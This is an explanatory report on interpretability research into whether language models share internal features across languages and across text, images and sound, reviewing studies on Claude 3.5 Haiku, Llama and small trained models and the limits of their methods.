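# Features shared across languages, compared with features shared across text, images and sound

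## Features, languages and modalities: the terms of the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, usually on text in many languages. A multimodal model handles text along with other modalities, or kinds of input, such as images and sound. Mechanistic interpretability studies what these networks compute internally. One of its better-supported findings is that the feature, or pattern of internal activity, that represents "large" when a model processes English often also represents "grand" in French and "大" in Chinese. This report compares such sharing across languages with sharing across modalities, where one feature might represent the word "dog", a photograph of a dog and the sound of a bark.

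Models might not have shared features even across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the company's research on its Claude models, describes the alternative, in which a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" would run in parallel, each handling requests in its own language. A multimodal model might likewise hold one set of features for words and another for pictures, with little connection between them. Telling shared features from separate ones takes some vocabulary and some tools, and the tools' failings matter nearly as much as their results.

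### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each (a list of numbers, hundreds to tens of thousands long). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector at a given position is

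h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of all that attention and MLPs added in layers 1 to ℓ)

where h₀ is the starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding scores the final vector against every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

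If the tokenizer keeps "grand" whole, the word gets the same starting vector in the English "a grand piano" and the French "un grand chien" ("a big dog"). Attention in these models draws only on the current token and those before it, so it then adds information from "a" in one case and "un" in the other, and the two vectors move apart. "Large" and "大" start from different vectors but can come to share a direction as the layers add to them.

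### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a direction in this internal activity that stands for one recognisable property or concept. If a model has a feature for dogs, multiplying a token's vector by the dog direction (a dot product) gives a large number for "dog" or "spaniel" and a number near zero for "invoice". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which a feature's activity must predict the presence of the concept and causally affect how the model treats it. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models encode more features than their vectors have entries, so researchers look for directions instead. Some concepts do not seem to lie along a straight direction, and a search for shared directions will miss them.

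The usual way to obtain a list of features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activity at one layer as a few active features out of many. It approximates the vector h as a weighted sum,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where each d is a feature's direction and each z is that feature's strength. In the standard version, training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total size of the weights, which leaves nearly all the weights at zero. On the French word "chien" the result might be a strong dog feature, a weaker feature for French text and a few dozen others. The full list of directions is the SAE's dictionary, commonly several times longer than the vector it describes.

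The features in a dictionary depend partly on the SAE that produced it. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half their features. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for "short". Something similar could happen across languages. If a feature for the word "chien" absorbs part of the general dog feature, a count of shared features will be too low.

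An SAE describes the activity at one point in a model, but not how a layer computes its output from its input. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP step, which lets researchers trace one feature's effect on later features. For example, a transcoder feature might activate when the incoming vector contains both "Texas" and "capital", and then make "Austin" more likely. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several later layers, so researchers do not have to track the same concept through a new feature at every layer.

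In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded the prompts on which the model was most confident, so the test was harder than average. Even so, the gap is large enough that findings from a transcoder are hypotheses about the original model.

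The same team uses these transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how features drove other features and the final output for a single prompt. Each link's weight is the activity of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target. In one example, the model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a feature for the word's initial letter in the right position, and those letter features promote a feature for the output "DAG". A set of connected features that carries out one task is called a circuit. "National" barely appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by changing which tokens the attention step draws on, which their method cannot explain because it holds attention fixed.

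The logit lens takes much less computation. It applies the unembedding to a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the output tokens closest to the layer's activity. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The continuation "C" might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place at the final layer. The method needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, and its result is always a list of vocabulary tokens. When that list is in English for a Chinese sentence, the activity lies near English output tokens, but this doesn't establish whether the model uses English in the computation.

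To answer that kind of question, researchers need to intervene by changing chosen features or activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The attribution graph had features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed these and switched on California features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

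The strength of the push matters when interpreting such results. The swaps that needed a stronger push were to places that are not US states, which may fit less naturally into the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

### How images and sound enter a language model

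Text in any language enters a model as tokens, each with a starting vector. Images and sound can enter by three routes, and the route affects what a comparison with languages can test.

Language models usually take in images or sound through an encoder and an adapter. The encoder is a separate network that processes the image or sound, and the adapter is a trained layer that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, describe how the system cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and feeds these "image tokens" to the transformer along with the text tokens. LLaVA, one of the models they tested, takes in images this way, and SALMONN handles audio similarly. A photograph of a dog therefore becomes hundreds of vectors, none of which belongs to the model's vocabulary. Developers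 usually train the encoder separately before connecting it to the language model, and its output may already separate dogs from cats. If dog features then appear early in the language model, the encoder or the adapter may be the main reason.

Developers can instead expand the model's vocabulary. A tokenizer for images or speech converts a picture or recording into a sequence of codes from a fixed set, and those codes become tokens alongside the words. The model can then produce pictures or speech as well as take them in, because it predicts these codes the same way it predicts words. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines one such model, CosyVoice3. Its 24-layer language model receives text and produces speech tokens, which further networks turn into a waveform.

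Some pictures are also text. In ASCII art, a face is made of brackets, dashes and letters. In SVG, a format for drawings, it is written as code, with commands such as "circle" followed by coordinates. Both pass through the text tokenizer, so even a model that has never received an image can process them. But a feature active on both the word "eye" and an eye in SVG code connects two kinds of text, so it is weak evidence about whether features are shared between text and photographs.

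The choice of route matters most for output. LLaVA takes in images but answers only in words, so it has no image output stage to compare with the stage at which a model turns a concept into French. In one of their tests on languages, Wu and colleagues checked whether middle-layer activity on Chinese text is closer to an English word than to its Chinese counterpart. An equivalent test for images can't be run on LLaVA, because its vocabulary has no image tokens.

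### The account under test

The account comes from research on languages. Lindsey and colleagues arrived at it by tracing one question through Claude 3.5 Haiku in English, French and Chinese. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, describe it as shared representations with language-specific decoding, and the semantic hub hypothesis of Wu and colleagues extends it to images and sound. It is really four claims:

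- The same features are active on both inputs, whether these are a sentence and its translation or a word and a picture of the thing.
- Changing those features changes the model's behaviour for both inputs.
- A shared middle sits between input and output stages that are specific to each language or modality.
- The shared fraction of features grows with model size.

Later sections test each claim, on languages and then on images and sound. They need separate tests because one can hold where another fails.

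Overlap is the usual measure of shared feature activity. It is the number of features active on both of two inputs divided by the number active on at least one. If an English paragraph activates 400 features, its French translation activates 500, and 300 are active on both, the overlap is 300 out of 600, or 0.5. This figure means little unless it is compared with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active on almost any text.

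A feature is shared if it is active on the same content in two or more languages or modalities. Being active on some input from each is not enough. In the CosyVoice3 study, 42.6% of SAE features were active on both text and speech at the embedding output, before any layer had added to the vectors. At that point each vector depends only on its own token, and a speech token covers only a short slice of sound, so it seems unlikely that many of those features could represent a concept like "dog" in both text and speech.

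Two features may both be labeled "dog" because someone looked at the inputs that activate them and saw dogs each time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that features with the same label may have different directions or causal roles, so conclusions about the geometry of text features do not automatically apply to images.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) formalizes this point for models that place images and texts in one joint space. It writes the direction of concept i as φᵢ for images and ψᵢ for text, and allows φᵢ ≠ ψᵢ. A standard SAE gives each feature a single direction, so using one feature for a concept in both modalities assumes that the two directions are the same. If they differ, the dictionary may contain two features for a concept such as "dog", one for images and one for text. A count of shared features would then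 miss the concept, even though the model represents it in both modalities.

Whether a feature affects the model's behaviour is a stricter test of sharing than whether it is active, because a feature can be active on a French sentence or a picture without later layers using it. To apply this test, researchers find features with English input, change them while the model processes French text or a picture, and check whether the answer changes correspondingly. Showing that the middle layers are shared requires measuring each layer separately, because an average over the whole model would hide the layers at either end that are specific to one language or modality.

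Testing the claim that larger models share more features between languages requires models that differ in little besides size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

A professional translator tries to keep the whole meaning of a sentence, whereas a caption such as "a dog on a beach" omits most of what the photograph shows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an image and its caption are not exactly equivalent in meaning. A lower overlap between image and caption than between sentence and translation may therefore reflect the looser pairing rather than how the model treats pictures.

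## Tracing one question asked in three languages

The case for shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku starts from one unfinished sentence. Lindsey and colleagues gave it to the model in three languages:

- English: The opposite of "small" is "
- French: Le contraire de "petit" est "
- Chinese: "小"的反义词是"

Each prompt stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer or its first piece. The model's top predictions are "large", "grand" and "大". The question suits tracing because it divides easily into an operation (find the opposite), a word to apply it to (small) and a language to answer in. The prompts also have almost no words in common, so a feature active on "small", "petit" and "小" can't be responding to spelling.

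### From word pieces to an answer

The researchers built an attribution graph for each prompt and described the French one in most detail. The tokenizer splits "contraire" ("opposite") into "contr" and "aire", neither of which means much alone. By the second piece, features for the whole word are active, and these activate more abstract features that also respond to other languages. "Petit" is a single token, and the features for smallness that activate there also respond to many languages.

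The remaining steps happen at the final token, the opening quotation mark, because the model predicts the next token from that position. In the first few layers, the features active there track the language. Some respond to opening quotation marks in French text and others to the beginnings of French documents. Different features play the same role in English and Chinese.

In the middle layers, a group of antonym features becomes active. In many languages, these features tend to activate just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. Here they activate "say large" features, which make words for "large" more likely as output. The French quotation-mark features then help activate a group that promotes "large" specifically in French, and "grand" becomes the top prediction. A "predict size" group also contributes, but more weakly, and the simplified diagrams omit it.

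The English and Chinese graphs have much the same layout, but the English quotation-mark features act less directly, which is one of several signs that English is the model's default output. In all three graphs, the model computes the opposite and tracks the language in parallel, then combines the two to produce a word.

### Changing the operation, the word and the language

If the operation, the word and the language are separate parts of the computation, it should be possible to replace one without changing the others. Lindsey and colleagues tried replacing each part in Claude itself, rather than in the transcoder's imitation of it. They settled the features' labels and groupings before measuring the results, so they could not pick groups that happened to work.

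To change the operation, the researchers first ran an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" and found a cluster of synonym features at the same depth as the antonym features. They then suppressed the antonym features in each of the three original prompts and switched on the synonym features. To change the word, they took features from the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" and inserted them at the "small", "petit" or "小" token. Many features at that token seem to respond only to the one word, so they instead swapped the features for size and heat, which most influenced the answer in the graphs. To change the language, they swapped the early features that track it.

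| Change | Old features | New features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | −5× | +6× | little | minuscule | word for "tiny" |
| "Small" to "hot" | −0.5× | +1.5× | cold | froid | word for "cold" |
| Language | −5× | +6× | 大 | big | grand |

The multipliers give the strength of each change relative to the features' normal activity. A negative multiplier means that the researchers pushed a feature below zero. In the bottom row, the English prompt received Chinese language features, the French prompt English ones and the Chinese prompt French ones. The model predicted only the first piece of two of the words shown, "min" for "minuscule" and "f" for "froid".

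The operation and word swaps are the important evidence for shared features, because in both, features taken from English prompts produced a suitable answer in French and Chinese. If the model had a separate French circuit for synonyms, it would be unclear why English synonym features produce "minuscule" in French. The language swap instead suggests that the model can give the result of the same search in a different language.

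The swaps also had roughly the expected effects inside the model. Replacing antonym with synonym reduced the "say large" features to 20% of their normal activity or less and left features earlier in the circuit unchanged. Replacing "small" with "hot" left the antonym and quotation-mark features within about 10% of normal. Language was harder to isolate. In two of the three language swaps, only one of the untouched feature groups lost much activity, but in the third swap, three groups fell, to 65%, 39% and 76% of normal. One of these was presumably the group that promotes "large" in the original language, which was expected to fall. The drop in the other two suggests that the language features also have some effect on the rest of the computation.

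These internal effects are weaker evidence than the model's answers. The method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some features before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the change in the model's output as the most important check.

### What a sixfold push can establish

The synonym features had to reach about four times their activity on the synonym prompt before the answer changed, and the researchers applied them at six times, a strength they describe as unnatural. On the prompt that asks for a synonym, normal activity goes with a synonym as the answer, so why isn't the same activity enough here?

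A likely reason is that the swap replaces only part of what makes the model produce an opposite. The word "opposite" is still in the prompt, so its features are still active. The transcoder also misses some of the model's computation, and that part still pushes the answer towards "large". The new features have to outweigh all of this. Another possibility is that activity so far outside the usual range makes later layers behave in ways they never do on ordinary text. The answer might then change by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

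The model's answers count against the second explanation, at least in its simplest form, because a push that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce a French word for "tiny" on the French prompt and a Chinese one on the Chinese prompt. The threshold of about four times was also fairly consistent across the three languages. If the synonym features belonged mainly to English, English would probably need a weaker push than Chinese.

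The experiment supports the claim that the synonym features can affect the answer in all three languages, but it does not establish that these features, at their normal strength, account for most of how the model finds a synonym in French. It gives firmer evidence for a shared representation of the word "hot" than for a shared representation of the operation of finding a synonym, because the researchers added the features for "hot" at only 1.5 times their normal activity and suppressed the original features at half strength.

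Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, ran a related test on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the model normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". The model's graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position after the start marker, the continuation became "basket for the Boston Celtics". The subject stayed the same when the language changed, as it did in Claude. But this was one illustrative continuation. It was also a looser test than the swaps in Claude, because the researchers only suppressed the Spanish features, whereas the swaps also put in features for a chosen new language.

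### Twenty features active, ten in every graph

Lindsey and colleagues support the label "multilingual" with two counts. Of the 27 features in the groups they gave this label, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned attribution graphs.

The counts differ because a feature can be active on a prompt without appearing in its pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that roughly a hundred features are active at each token, which makes a full graph unreadable, so they remove the features and connections that contribute least to the output. Their default settings typically remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. A feature for smallness could be active on both "petit" and "小" but contribute much less to the Chinese answer, perhaps because other features contribute more there. It would then count as active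 on both prompts but appear only in the French graph.

The count of 20 therefore bears on the claim that the same features are active on both inputs. There is much less agreement in the count of 10, which bears on the stronger claim that the same features drive the answer. Lindsey and colleagues note that the set of influential features varies quite a bit between prompts.

The count of 10 may be somewhat too low. Pruning removes features below a cutoff, so a feature just above it in two languages and just below it in the third counts as missing from the third. The antonym features also appear to work largely by changing which tokens the model attends to. The graphs leave out this effect, so the pruning may understate the features' importance.

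Neither number estimates how much Claude shares between languages in general. The researchers selected the 27 features from groups they already considered multilingual, and they chose the prompt because its graph was informative. Their overlap measurement on translated paragraphs is better suited to estimating general sharing because it does not start from a hand-picked circuit.

They looked at three more facts in the same languages: the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each case, a small set of nodes, active in every language, linked the subject to the answer. For the eggplant question, these were features for eggplant, for colour and for saying "purple". The shared nodes made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but between 10% and 58% of the paths ran through them. That is a large share for so few nodes, though at the low end nine-tenths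 of the paths did not pass through them.

Some of the three facts also test sharing better than others. The symbol for gold is "Au" in all three languages, so the model could use one "say Au" feature just because the output is the same. The eggplant prompt is more convincing because "purple" and "violette" are different words.

### The step the graphs leave out

The graphs show features for "small" and for antonyms leading to features for "large", but they do not explain how the model gets from one to the other. This is because the antonym features act mainly through attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness in their analysis.

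An attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, selects which earlier tokens to draw on and then moves information from them to the current token, often transforming it on the way. Attribution graphs show how information moves but not why the head selected those tokens. In this case, a graph can trace information from "petit" to the final quotation mark, but it doesn't explain why the head drew on "petit" or why that information promoted "large" instead of "small".

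Some attention heads can reverse a meaning as they move it. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes heads that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south", in models of several sizes and designs. The Anthropic team had suspected that similar heads produced opposites in Claude, but could not check this with their original method.

In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, part of the same team returned to the French prompt with a way of explaining where a head looks. Before normalisation, the score that a head gives to an earlier token is

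score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q is the vector at the current position, x_k is the vector at the earlier position, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Each vector is approximately a weighted sum of features, as in a sparse autoencoder, so the score can be multiplied out into a sum of terms. Apart from some leftover terms for errors and constants, each term pairs one feature at the current position with one feature at the earlier position. A large positive term means that this pair of features makes the head look there.

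On the French prompt, a limited set of heads performed the step from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the current position and features for adjectives at the earlier position helped to direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to predict the French for "large" and began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" ("little") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

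This fills in part of the missing step and makes the circuit more believable, since removing the instruction to find an opposite leaves the model with something close to the original word. The explanation is still incomplete, because a head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens. Why it attends to one of them depends partly on the scores of the others, and the method does not directly explain that competition. The test also used only the French prompt, so it does not show whether the same heads reverse "small" in English and "小" in Chinese, which matters a good deal for the claim of a shared circuit.

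### Looking for the same circuit in Llama

Claude's internals are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for a comparable circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. A neuron here is a single entry in the vector that an MLP computes between its input and its output.

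Single neurons are often harder to interpret than features, but they are part of the model, so studying them directly avoids the errors that an imitation of the model can introduce. Arora and colleagues had first checked whether neurons give circuits of a manageable size. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the base model's relevant behaviour, which made the circuit about as compact as one made of SAE features.

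The antonym task had 54 prompts, covering six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. The English version asks "What is the opposite of big?" For each prompt, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. They multiplied the neuron's activity by the effect a small change in that activity would have on the scores, and kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. Like the attribution graphs, this calculation holds attention patterns fixed.

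They then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on one of three properties of the prompt: its language, its concept (the word it asks about) or its attribute (size, speed or temperature). The measure was

AUROC = P(contribution on a prompt with the property > contribution on a prompt without it)

for a randomly chosen pair of prompts. A neuron unrelated to the property scores about 0.5. A score of 1 means that the neuron contributed more on every prompt with the property than on any prompt without it, and a score of 0 means the reverse. The researchers concentrated on neurons at 0.9 or above and at 0.1 or below.

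Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded language, and tens encoded concept and attribute. Arora and colleagues found language neurons at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers. They found concept neurons in the early and middle layers and attribute neurons only in the middle layers. This roughly matches the findings in Claude, where the language features are near the first and last layers and the features for size and opposites are closer to the middle.

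Some individual neurons are good evidence of sharing across languages. One in layer 16, automatically described as "the word 'hot' or its variants", scored 1.000 for "hot". This means that it contributed more on each of the nine prompts about "hot", one per language, than on any of the 45 about other words. It therefore played a part in answering the question in Hindi and Arabic as well as in English. A neuron in layer 14 scored 1.000 for temperature in the same way, across 18 prompts about "hot" and "cold". Nine languages in several scripts are a broader test than the three used with Claude.

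The scoring can overcount language neurons, though. All the prompts in one language have the same wording except for one word, so a neuron that responds to any fixed part of that wording will look like a language neuron. One neuron with a perfect score for English responds to the word "Answer", which appears in the prompt template. One with a perfect score for German responds to "Ant", presumably because of "Antwort", the German for "answer". The hundreds of neurons counted as language neurons probably include many like these, which may not represent a language at all.

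Concept neurons have a related problem. Every question about "big" has the answer "small", so the score cannot distinguish a neuron for the word in the question from a neuron for the answer. A neuron in layer 27 (of 32, numbered from 0) scored 1.000 for "big", but its description mentions phrases that denote small things, so it looks more like a neuron for the answer. Several other neurons with perfect concept scores are also in layers 24 to 27, later than the researchers' summary suggests. There was less ambiguity in Claude, because the researchers changed the features at the "small" token, before the model had produced any answer.

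Arora and colleagues did not find two parts of the Claude circuit in Llama. They found no single neuron for the antonym relation across all the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself. The missing antonym neuron is more striking, because in their study of state capitals they found one neuron that was active on every prompt. Changing that neuron's strength alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

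Llama may still have a shared representation of opposites. In Claude, the antonym representation was a group of transcoder features, and a transcoder can combine a pattern spread over many neurons into one feature. A search for one neuron would miss such a pattern. If the antonym step in Llama works mainly by directing attention, as it seems to in Claude, the calculation would also understate the neurons involved. And all 54 prompts ask for an opposite, so the AUROC score, which needs prompts with and without a property, can't be used to look for the relation. Adding questions about synonyms would have made that possible.

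Perhaps the larger limitation is that the Llama evidence for antonyms consists of estimated contributions and neuron descriptions. Arora and colleagues changed neurons in the capitals task and observed the effect on the answers, but they report no equivalent of the "small" to "hot" swap for the antonym task. Their results therefore show that, in a second model and in more languages, some of the same units contribute to the answer whichever language the question is in. They do not yet show that replacing those units' values in one language with values taken from another would change Llama's answer to match.

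## How text enters and leaves the shared layers

Before a model can use the features it shares between languages, it has to join fragments such as "contr" and "aire" into words. Afterwards, it has to turn a concept back into a token of one language. Researchers have studied both steps most closely in open models, where they can control the training data or train only some of the layers.

### Joining fragments into words

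Researchers call the joining of fragments detokenization. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the MLPs supply a representation of the whole word at the word's last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the role of attention from that of the MLPs, mainly in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

They split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and compared the result with the model's own vector for the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Near the end of the model, "poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

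Both words end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from what attention carries over from the first fragment. For pairs like this, the researchers copied the attention output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0) moved the result 53% of the way to the successful word. For pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53%. Attention passes on a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

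Words split into two fragments were mostly complete by layer 2, and words split into six by layer 6. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The number of layers depended on how a model represents word order. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens generally needed one to five layers, and models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. These results cover only English words that did not need splitting, because rare words and names that are always split have no intact version to compare with.

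### A score for how multilingual a feature is

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models to follow text in several languages from input to output. The February 2026 version of their study centres on four GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters (numbers that training adjusts). All four were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so any difference between the four models should come from the training mixture. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, on activity sampled equally from the five languages.

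They gave every transcoder feature a multilingual score. For each language, they counted the 16-token sequences on which the feature was active at least once, and divided by the total for all languages to get that language's share, p. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Suppose a feature is active on 40 English, 40 French and 20 German sequences, and on no Arabic or Chinese ones. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.055 and log 5 is about 1.609, so the score, which is their ratio, is about 0.66. Scores range from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature active equally in all five. A feature active equally in just two languages scores 0.43.

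The score depends on where a feature is active, not on what it responds to, so even a feature for commas would score close to 1.

### Low, high, low

Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. The average was low in the early layers, rose sharply to a peak in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with all four training mixtures, including the one that was 90% English. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, had a similar profile, apart from a jump in the last layer that the researchers tentatively attributed to how they trained its transcoder. The profile was flat in a set of much smaller models with only four layers, perhaps because four layers are too few for separate stages. Some speech models have a comparable profile, with speech-like activity in the early and late layers and text-like activity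 in the middle.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, used another method and found much the same pattern in Qwen-3-32B, a far larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared a prompt's average vector with that of its English translation. The similarity rose quickly in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and dropped near the end.

The low scores at the two ends probably have different causes. Most layer-0 features in the GPT-2-style models respond to a single token. A feature for the token "chien" gets a low score because the word is French, even if the feature represents nothing about French as a language. Some late features respond to nearly any text in one language.

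Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a stricter test that excludes most single-word features. They counted a feature as language-specific only if, in its language, it was active on more than a tenth of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples, and if it was active less than half as often in any other language. Only 540 of about two million SAE features for Llama 3.2 1B passed the test, which covered 15 languages, and most of these were in the middle to late layers. Features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. This suggests that the first stage is specific to a language's vocabulary, while the last stage is specific to the language itself.

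The profile also depends on the word that the model has to predict. In the attribution graphs of Harrasse and colleagues, content words, such as the one that completes "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", pass through groups of features with high scores in the middle layers. Prepositions, such as the "of" that follows "It was a piece" or the "de" that follows "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), rely mostly on language-specific features throughout. This is expected, because the choice of preposition often depends on the language. The idea of a shared middle therefore describes how models handle meaning better than it describes how they handle every token.

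### Turning a concept into one language

In the late layers, a few features are each active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Most of the exceptions come at the start of a sequence, where the model may not yet distinguish French from English or German. The attribution graphs connect these late features directly to early features and to the token embeddings, which are the tokens' starting vectors. An early signal that the text is French can stay in the residual stream until a late feature uses it. In Claude, features for French quotation marks had a similar role, but Harrasse and colleagues did not find such context-specific features consistently.

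To test whether the late features control the output language, the researchers set the features for one language to zero and added those for another, at the strengths they had on a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens, but it usually did not reach first place unless the researchers also changed other features or searched for a strength that worked. The late features contribute to the choice of language, but so does something else, either other features or the part of the computation that the transcoder misses.

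Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% of the features specific to non-English languages are also specific to English in the most balanced model, and 84% in the model trained on 90% English. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so overlaps this large should be impossible. The percentages must come from some other calculation, and they are not good evidence about sharing.

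Training experiments separate the input and output stages without a transcoder. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, by training only some of its 32 layers. When they trained the last ten layers, the model learned to translate words into the new language with high accuracy, but training the first ten gave no improvement. Translation out of the new language depended on the front layers, and training the rear layers did almost nothing until the trained range reached the front.

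When Salim and colleagues trained only the outermost quarter of the layers, split evenly between the two ends, the results came within 2–3% of training the whole model. When they trained the same number of layers in the centre instead, word translation was about as poor as in the untrained model. They also updated the input embeddings, the unembedding or both, without counting them as layers, so these updates may explain some of the improvement. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to read a language in its first layers and write it in its last, while reusing most of the layers between.

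A model can also get the concept right but reply in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B multiple-choice questions in six languages. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, the model chose the right answer 51.77% of the time and replied in that language 45.17% of the time. With English instructions, accuracy rose to 60.50%, but only 8.35% of replies were in the language of the question. Some of the other replies are hardly errors, since English is a reasonable choice after English instructions. Training only the final layers, which hold 3–5% of the parameters, gives stronger evidence. It raised the share of replies in the intended language above 98%, about the same as training the whole model.

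*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes a related failure in translating single words from 3 source languages into 36 target languages. The middle layers often represented the right concept as a word in a widely used language, but the last layers then failed to produce the word in a less common target language. On this account, when a model gives a wrong answer in such a language, it may have represented the correct one a few layers earlier.

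### Why Arabic starts at a disadvantage

The balanced tokenizer still split words into more pieces in some of the five languages than in others, using 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.53 in English. Harrasse and colleagues also measured how well the token boundaries match morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, and Arabic scored 0.10 against 0.42 for English. For example, the tokenizer splits English "reading" into the morphemes "read" and "ing", but it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", which are not morphemes. After a check with single-language tokenizers, the researchers attributed the difference to the structure of Arabic words rather than an unfair share of the vocabulary.

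The attribution graphs show that a 12-layer model uses its first third, layers 0 to 3, to reassemble Arabic words before it can do much work on meaning. The more pieces a language's words are split into, the weaker the links from its tokens to the features that produce the answer (a correlation of −0.82). Busigin and Pinter found that models that learn absolute positions, as these do, join tokens into words more slowly, so reassembly may take fewer layers in models that use relative positions.

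Fragmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. On the Arabic version of the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is", the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of features for men and women and failed to give the right answer. The models trained on 50% English or less had this group. All four models use the same tokenizer, so the difference must come from training. Arabic made up 2.5% of the training text for the 90% English model and 12.5% for the 50% English model.

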